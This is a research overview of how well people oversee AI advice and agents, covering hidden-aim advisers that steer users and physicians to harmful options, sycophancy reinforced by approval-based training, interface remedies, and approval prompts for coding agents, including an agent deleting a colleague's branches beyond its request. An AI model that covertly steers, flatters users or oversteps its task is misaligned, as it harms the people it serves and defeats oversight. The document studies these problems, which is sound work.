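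One group of participants had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded 100 points for getting the user to choose a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
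| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal troubles: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Personal troubles: switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the published version, reports a shift towards inferior options of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal troubles. The psychological tactics did not reliably increase this shift. In the purchase scenarios they seem mainly to have made the adviser easier to suspect, which suggests that watching for obvious pressure would catch the clumsier advisers but miss others that do as much harm.

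The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had participants' personality profiles, which most real products would lack. Participants were also lay people with no special knowledge of the options, so professionals might resist.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested that hope with 225 neurocritical care physicians, who treat severe brain injuries and bleeds. The physicians made a series of decisions about anonymised cases. Each used the same model twice, without knowing that it had been instructed to steer them towards the right options one time and towards harmful options the other. A panel of experts had agreed which options were right and which were harmful.

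The physicians made harmful choices in 2% of the targeted decisions with the well-intentioned version and 49% with the hostile one. Their rate of correct decisions dropped from 83% to 25%, and experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting deliberate steering.

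These experiments show how vulnerable people are to an adviser that works against them, but not how often advisers do so. A hospital's supplier has little reason to instruct its software to harm patients. The likelier dangers are an aim that conflicts slightly with the patient's interest, such as favouring the supplier's own follow-up service, or a hostile instruction inserted by an outsider. The hospital couldn't count on its physicians to notice either, so whoever controls and inspects the model's instructions would be responsible for catching them.

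### Why did eight weeks of covert persuasion do so little?

An experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), gave a very different result. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

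Part of the gap between experiments is probably because people hold political opinions firmly, while few have strong feelings about fitness trackers or how to weight farms in an analysis. That can't explain the gap within this experiment, because the same kind of opinion moved by 21 points when the chatbot argued openly.

Concealment doesn't explain it well either. Covert influence was strong in the experiments by Sabour and by Barrit, and it has changed political views too. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking, using a tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the tool's bias without their noticing, and warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift.

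A better explanation is how much of the conversation concerned the decision. Someone using a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy, so eight weeks of use could include only a few minutes of argument about it. The autocomplete users had to write about the issue, and the physicians had to decide what to do next for a patient. Timing may also matter, since an opinion measured shortly after a conversation has had less time to drift back than one formed over two months.

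If this is right, the political result is little reassurance about oversight, because a reviewer works in the situation where the effects were large. She is thinking about one decision, needs to reach an answer, and has an assistant that offers one with reasons.

### Telling people what they want to hear

An assistant can also damage a reviewer's judgement through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by praising weak work or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in which chatbots were on average 49% more likely than people to affirm the existing view of someone asking for advice. Participants who took advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right.

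If an assistant tends to agree with a reviewer whether or not she is right, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. Suppose a radiologist is right about 80% of doubtful scans and asks an assistant whether it agrees with her. If it agrees with 90% of her right readings and 20% of her wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that she is right to about 95%. If it also agrees with 80% of her wrong readings, the chance rises only to about 82%. She has then learned almost nothing, but she may well feel as reassured as if she had asked a colleague.

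An AI model's tendency to agree with its user can get worse when it has more information about them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that tested five models with and without background from two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The models often agreed more when they had this background, and for three of them, a condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase. One model showed no significant change, so developers can apparently avoid the problem.

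*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using automated classifiers to find exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70. In a typical case involving beliefs, Claude emphatically validated a user's doubtful theory. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

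These rates describe potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Even the severe cases would add up to over a thousand conversations in the sample, and a popular chatbot handles many times more conversations than the sample contains. More troubling, users gave a thumbs-up more often to exchanges with greater potential for harm. Ratings fell below average where a transcript suggested that a user had gone on to act against their own values, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the exchanges well.

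People's satisfaction can mislead in the same way when money is at stake. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. A stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average than a weaker one. Yet employees rated the two models' deals almost the same for fairness, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties.

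### How training on approval reinforces it

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. Raters compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly on that prediction. If raters slightly prefer flattery, this training can give the model a strong tendency to flatter.

In the standard method, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer over the accurate one in 55% of comparisons. The difference is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training that runs to its theoretical optimum changes the chatbot's behaviour like this:

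odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(difference in score / β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. With β at 0.05, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of about 55. A chatbot that flattered users half the time before training would do so about 98% of the time afterwards, even though the raters only slightly preferred flattery. Real training stops short of the optimum and also rewards other qualities, but it still pushes the chatbot towards flattery unless the reward penalises it.

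In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Given what Sharma and colleagues found, a developer that relied on user ratings would reward some of the exchanges it most needs to prevent.

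### What would support a reviewer's judgement?

An assistant could start by stating how uncertain it is. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafted reports on security alerts for a company's analysts. When it did not commit to a verdict, the analysts kept its work and made the decision themselves, as a designer would hope. On 26 tickets, about a quarter of the total, they also deleted its statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Of the 40 alerts it had called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. They may have been right, since they could have had information the companion lacked, but anyone who later read a report without that statement would not learn that the companion had been uncertain.

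Asking the radiologist for her view first should also help, because an assistant that answers first tends to anchor her judgment. The next section covers experiments on this. But if she types her reading into the conversation, a sycophantic assistant may simply agree with it. It would be safer to record her reading where the assistant can't see it, let the assistant reach its own answer, and then show her both.

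Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents make decision points visible and give the best argument for each option. In their trial, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) suggests that users request these explanations in the standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. That is practical for four choices in an hour, but a long analysis may involve hundreds, and explaining every one would make the few that matter hard to find. The agent therefore has to select which choices to show, and a user who sees only those still relies on its judgement about which ones deserve her attention.

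Reporting failures matters because they don't show in a finished product. An agent may try three statistical methods, find that two give implausible results, and present the third. An analyst who sees only the third can't judge whether the agent had a good reason to reject the others. The agent could list what it tried, which checks failed and what it left undone. This would most help users like the heavy delegators in Ma and colleagues' study, who got furthest through the task and were least likely to have looked at the agent's work.

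Finally, an agent can ask before it takes a consequential step, which developers usually take to mean one that is hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money. In the cooperative trial, the most consequential step may have been choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. That choice changes nothing outside the analysis and would not trigger a typical request for permission. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives similar examples of what researchers need to check, including which methods an agent used and whether it overlooked conflicting evidence. Scientists say they want to check these things, but the cooperative trial shows that people may not do so when an agent gives them a plausible answer.

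### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within boundaries OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

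In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's legitimate ability to supervise and correct AI. Claude should also express no more or less confidence than it has, offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. On long tasks, it should look for ways to ask people questions without stopping work, keep its choices clear and reversible, and pause before potentially destructive actions. If it can't complete a task as specified, it should report that instead of bypassing a safeguard.

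The difference would show in a request like the cooperative's. When an analyst clearly asks for a quick estimate, a model that puts faithfulness to her instruction first might choose a measure of productivity and proceed, while one that gives more weight to her independent thinking might stop to show her the choice. Neither document settles the case, because OpenAI's value of human agency could also support stopping, and Anthropic also wants Claude to be helpful and not waste people's time.

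Anthropic's priority on oversight mainly concerns whether people can correct, retrain or shut down an AI system. The analysts in the cooperative trial could have overruled the agent at any moment, but in 86% of the decisions they went along with a coin flip. A model could therefore respect human control completely and still leave its reviewer with little independent judgement. The passages on balance and independent thinking address that problem more directly.

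Both documents state aims that a model may not achieve. The trial does not fairly test Anthropic's aims, because the researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side. The runs without such an instruction show that the agent had consistent preferences, but not whether it would have explained the alternatives to an analyst. Researchers could use the same design to test directly whether balanced argument protects people's judgement. They could give the agent a randomly chosen preference, tell half the analysts' agents to present the best case for both options, and compare the two groups. If balanced argument helps, the 72-point gap should shrink. Comparing the rates of serious flaws would show whether it also has a downside.

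## Which interface changes help people judge AI advice?

A hospital that buys a bleed detector usually can't change the model. It has more say over whether the radiologist sees a simple flag, a probability or a written explanation, and whether she sees anything before recording her own reading. Designers have proposed many interface changes like these to reduce overreliance, and researchers have tested several on doctors, lenders and other professionals.

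If the AI is right in most test cases, an interface that just makes people agree with it more often will raise people's scores, even though they catch fewer errors. A fair test therefore needs separate results for right and wrong advice, which not all of these experiments provide.

### Do explanations help?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Researchers had long expected explanations to prevent overreliance by helping people notice when an AI had a bad reason for its answer.

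Language models can now write fluent arguments for their recommendations, whereas earlier systems highlighted words. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such arguments with MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects with a social purpose. In the study, 228 people screened 48 entries to a health contest. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third also saw written reasons. Experts graded all the entries, which gave the researchers a standard for judging the screeners' choices (ESSEC Knowledge, *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*).

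Screeners who saw written reasons with the AI's recommendations followed the AI more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) traces the extra compliance to subjective criteria, where screeners with written reasons followed the AI 12 percentage points more often. On objective criteria, the difference was not significant. Screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective grounds for failing an entry, as measured by mouse movements, overrode it more often, especially when they saw the written reasons. So written reasons could help people disagree with the AI when they made claims people could check.

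*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), another version of the research, found that the reasons made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more entries that the experts would have kept. This matters in a contest with several rounds because later judges can remove a weak entry but may never see a rejected one. Both versions found that the reasons did not improve on a recommendation alone, but they differ on whether people given written reasons still did better than people with no AI.

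### The same explanation for patients and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised version published in Nature Medicine, August 2026) examined right and wrong AI advice separately. The study asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the image regions behind the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

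| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations led to the highest overall accuracy (last column), although the overall differences between formats could be due to chance. They also led to the lowest accuracy when the AI was wrong, significantly lower than with a bare prediction. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was higher only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, written explanations would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that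 was right less than about 58% of the time.

One of the misleading explanations shows why laypeople found them hard to resist. The AI had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Anyone could confirm this by looking at the picture, but it takes medical training to know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

The team also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall. The physicians' own results are weak evidence for that, because their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time and wrong advice could not lower it much. With AI they reached about 33%, although the AI itself was right about 79% of the time, which suggests that they also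 ignored much of its good advice. It is more convincing that 320 medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than a bare prediction did. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 17.7 points with an explanation and 25.8 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without any AI. That could help a clinic that asks for a second opinion whenever its doctors feel unsure.

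### Does it help to see the AI's reasoning step by step?

Radiologists benefited more from explanations in a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of the 101 American radiologists was given 20 published cases. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a short diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

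The radiologists who saw the steps scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a short diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The study's figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' view that the steps helped radiologists recognise flawed advice. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of cases with the steps, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the short diagnosis, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct.

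A simpler reason for the higher scores is that the advice was better. Language models often answer more accurately when asked to reason in steps, and here GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with a short answer. That extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but it disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. That analysis leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it was less likely to detect an effect. A hospital still has a reason to ask its model for steps, but it shouldn't assume that reading them will help radiologists find the errors.

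Doctors use ranked lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, but when GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five and its first choice was wrong, radiologists gave that choice as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. GPT-4's first choice was also wrong more often in this format, on seven of the 20 cases, and some of those cases may have been harder for people too.

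### When does an explanation help?

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage either by doing the reading themselves or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about as much effort, so people tended to accept the answer without doing either. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. A rough inequality shows why. A check is worth a reviewer's time if

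time the check takes < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × time she would give to prevent the error

Suppose 5% of a tool's answers are wrong, a check reveals 60% of the errors, and a radiologist would spend two hours to prevent one error. A check is then worth up to 3.6 minutes of her time (5% × 60% × 120 minutes), so she should do a one-minute check but skip a five-minute one. If the tool's error rate falls to 1%, a check has to take less than about 43 seconds. As an AI improves, an explanation therefore has to make checking faster to remain worthwhile.

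An explanation can change either side of this inequality. A mark on the scan reduces the time needed to check a suspected bleed, because the radiologist knows where to look. A page of fluent argument may leave that time unchanged but lower her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. She then checks less, which is sensible only if the argument is more convincing when the advice is right. The explanations given to the laypeople judging moles evidently didn't meet this condition.

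Showing evidence for and against a claim may work better than a one-sided explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites fact-checking research in which a language model gave both kinds of evidence for each claim, and people relied less on its wrong verdicts. With a one-sided explanation, readers have to find the counter-evidence themselves, which is often the slowest part of checking. The ranked list for radiologists also included rival diagnoses, but its order indicated which one to prefer.

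### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think before they see or accept the AI's answer, instead of giving them more to read. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the idea into research on AI advice from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. People in the experiment planned healthier meals with an AI's suggestions. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

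These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but people liked them less. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* describes the same trade-off in later work, along with the extra time some of these designs take. In the original experiment, the designs mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought.

A trial found no overall advantage in answering before consulting the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to work through in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and commented on both. Some saw the AI's analysis from the start. Others first answered using ordinary resources such as search engines and medical references, then consulted the AI and could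 revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before consulting the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and what to do next, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). They also took an average of 57 seconds less per case, but this difference was not statistically significant.

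These results don't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI scored higher than the physicians did alone, so relying on it more would tend to raise scores, and the study did not insert errors to see who would catch them. Answering first did reveal some of the AI's effects, which a hospital would miss if it recorded only final answers. After consulting the AI, physicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

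The trial also showed that the AI can anchor on the person's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI was instructed to ignore the physician's answers, but this evidently was not enough. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a language model should keep the physician's answers out of the prompt until the model has produced its own.

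### What if the AI gets worse?

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) examined a harder question, whether answering first helps people notice that an AI has started to fail. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% did so when asked directly.

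Physicians who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. By the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians had to override it to be right. Those who formed their own view first did so 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This difference may not be reliable, because the study had only 48 physicians, many of them still in training. The researchers had also mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which makes it unlike most failures in a clinic. Still, the experiment gives no sign that forming a view first protected physicians from the AI's errors.

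The most likely reason is that answering before seeing the AI's advice helps a reviewer only if the answer is good. A physician who can't tell two heart murmurs apart may record a guess, then drop it when the AI disagrees or keep it even when the AI is right.

The skin-image study offers only modest support for having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues recommend this order because people who saw the AI's answer first seemed to defer to it more. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. But this is a crude measure of deference, because the AI got only two or three cases wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing all of those cases, and so of counting as deferential.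 By the end of the task, the order made no significant difference to accuracy for physicians or laypeople.

Some evidence also favors showing the AI's advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Answering first may therefore reduce the benefit of good advice. A hospital might accept this because answering first also creates a record of what its radiologists thought before they saw the AI's answer. The hospital can use that record to measure how often they abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one.

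### Showing confidence, or showing less of it

If an AI reports its confidence, reviewers could see which answers need a closer look. The confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. If a calibrated tool gives each of 100 scans an 80% chance of showing a bleed, about 80 of them will show one. Reviewers must also use the number well. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did worse when they saw an uncertain prediction than when they saw none.

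Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose giving people less detail. A loan officer sees only whether an applicant's score is above or below a stated threshold, not the exact score. This removes information, so it can help only if people use the full score badly.

Suppose a bank should lend to anyone more likely than not to repay. The AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, while the loan officer thinks the chance is 40%. She averages the two, gets 47.5%, and refuses the loan. Now suppose she knows only that the score is above 50%, and that applicants in that group repay 75% of the time on average. Averaging 40% and 75% gives 57.5%, so she approves the loan. She is still giving the AI too little weight, but she now reaches the decision that its score supports.

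To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Hoong had 150 loan specialists assess simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI score, some saw the exact probability, and the rest saw only whether it was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. In theory, the 50% threshold was best, and the specialists who had it were the most accurate. They were four percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the exact probability, and six points more accurate than those who saw no score. Given a choice, more than half of the participants preferred a threshold or no score to the exact probability.

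The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so they would have done best by following its score every time. The four-point gain closed 40% of the gap, which left them about six points worse than a program that approved every applicant above 50%. This is good evidence that a coarse signal makes people accept more good advice, but it hardly tests whether they can catch bad advice. A radiologist who knows that a patient takes blood thinners might want to know whether the tool's score was 49% or 2%, and "below threshold" would hide the difference.

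The threshold also depends on the harm that each mistake does:

threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

Participants in the experiment earned the same bonus for every correct decision, so both kinds of mistake cost them the same amount and the threshold was 50%. If missing a bleed does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the formula gives 5%. A supplier that used 50% in that case would leave many dangerous scans unflagged.

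One threshold may not suit everyone. Men and women did about equally well without the AI, but its help improved men's accuracy nearly four times as much as women's because the men were more willing to rely on its scores. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from past decisions would add another 2.5 points on average. A bank or hospital would need many past decisions with known outcomes and would have to keep updating the thresholds as people changed how they used the tool.

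### A traffic light from other models

A nudge changes what people notice but leaves them free to choose. In an earlier trial, Qazi and colleagues found that flawed advice misled physicians even after a course on language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested nudges as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 similarly trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases.

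One part of the design was a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. In the other part, three language models from different families rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice for each case, and physicians saw the average rating as a number and a coloured traffic light. Physicians who received both parts scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the advice alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

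This is among the more promising results for an interface change, because half of the advice was wrong and physicians could not have scored well by simply following it. But the score combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting the planted errors and how much from trusting sound advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. The light directs attention but also gives the physician a second opinion from three other models, and some of the gain may come from the quality of that opinion.

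Such a light could save a reviewer a lot of time. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong, and the light turns red for eight of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. About 58 will be marked red, and about 14% of those will be wrong, compared with 1% of the whole set. A physician who has time to examine only 58 recommendations closely would find far more errors in these than in a random sample. But she would be less likely to catch the two errors marked green, because the light would give her a reason not to check them.

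The light is useful only if the other models make different mistakes from the one giving the advice. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may misread a case in the same way because they were trained on similar texts. The light would then be green for some of the errors a physician most needs to see. A hospital should test the light on mistakes its own AI has made, as well as on planted ones.

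### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Catching errors | Accepting good advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Worse for laypeople, by 6.5 points against a bare prediction; more wrong rejections in the MIT Solve contest | Better for laypeople, by 4.8 points | Time to read it |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No clear change for Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists | Slightly better | Three times as much text as a short answer |
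| Ranked list of diagnoses | Probably worse | Slightly worse | More than three times as much text |
| Answering first | Better in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment; no better with heart sounds | Possibly worse: 8.9 points lower on diagnosis and next steps in Everett and colleagues' trial | About a minute more on a ten-minute case, possibly due to chance |
| Coarse signal | Hardly tested, since the loan specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not | Probably better: four points more accurate overall than with the full score | About 7% less |
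| Reminder and traffic light | Unclear: the 7.6-point gain covers right and wrong advice together | Unclear, for the same reason | A glance for the physician, plus three more models to run |

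## Can people oversee AI agents that act for hours?

A doctor or loan officer who receives an AI's advice can think about it before acting. An AI agent splits a task into many actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and these usually take effect immediately. Most stretches of agent work are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median of about 45 seconds for its coding agent, Claude Code. But the longest one in a thousand nearly doubled in length over three months, to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public interface, and most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers.

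An agent that works for hours produces more to check than a reviewer can read while it runs. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that agents work quickly and can act on many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread. Some steps, such as deleting data or sending an email, are hard to reverse. The person who has to catch the mistake is usually also the one who wants the task finished. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that a programmer has to review both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way, because the effects of those actions may never appear in the code.

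### One session with approval prompts

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices and to clean up old branches. (A branch is a separate line of work on the code, where programmers can make changes without affecting the main version.) The agent must request permission before it runs a command, and each request is called an approval prompt.

A developer can easily check an AI agent's first requests, which are to run the tests, change a file and run the tests again. She reads each command before approving it. The twelfth request is to run a script called setup.py. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses a similar prompt to show how little a command can reveal, since approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The developer would have to read the script to know what she is allowing, but she has run many like it without trouble, so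 she approves the command without reading the script.

A user might ask an agent to clean up old branches, meaning the ones on her own laptop. By the fortieth permission prompt, she is answering email between approvals. The agent has listed the branches on the company's shared server, picked out those that match a pattern, and asked to delete them. She approves because the command mentions branches and she did ask for a clean-up. This deletes a colleague's unfinished work from the server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar incident inside the company.

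The invoices now show the right date and the tests pass. If she reviews only the finished code, she will find nothing wrong. The agent didn't break any rule either, because she had given it access to the server. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, several software practitioners described agents that did more than asked while staying within the allowed workspace.

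If the session has 60 prompts and she spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes half an hour, which may be longer than she would need to fix the dates herself. At two seconds each, it takes two minutes.

### How often do people stop a dangerous command?

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default on several of the company's subscription plans. Users had been approving 97% of prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

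A reviewer who approves 97% of prompts may still be careful. If 995 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5%. A better test is whether people refuse the requests they should. Anthropic commissioned a study of this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

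The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Early in a session they refused about 17%, and after 50 or more prompts about 5%. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic's published figures allow a fuller comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

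Having the testers review commands after the check would have added very little protection. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% may not apply to developers working on their own code. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and in a test environment a destructive command can look like part of the exercise. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could come from a few people who are always vigilant or many who are vigilant occasionally. Some of the decline within sessions may also reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

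Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and automatic approval lets the agent work for longer. Its earlier results were slightly worse, with a previous version of the check missing 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had overstepped inside the company. The company said then that the check was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises customers to review such changes themselves.

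Data from real use supports the study's finding, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a setting, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

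### Too many prompts, or uninformative ones?

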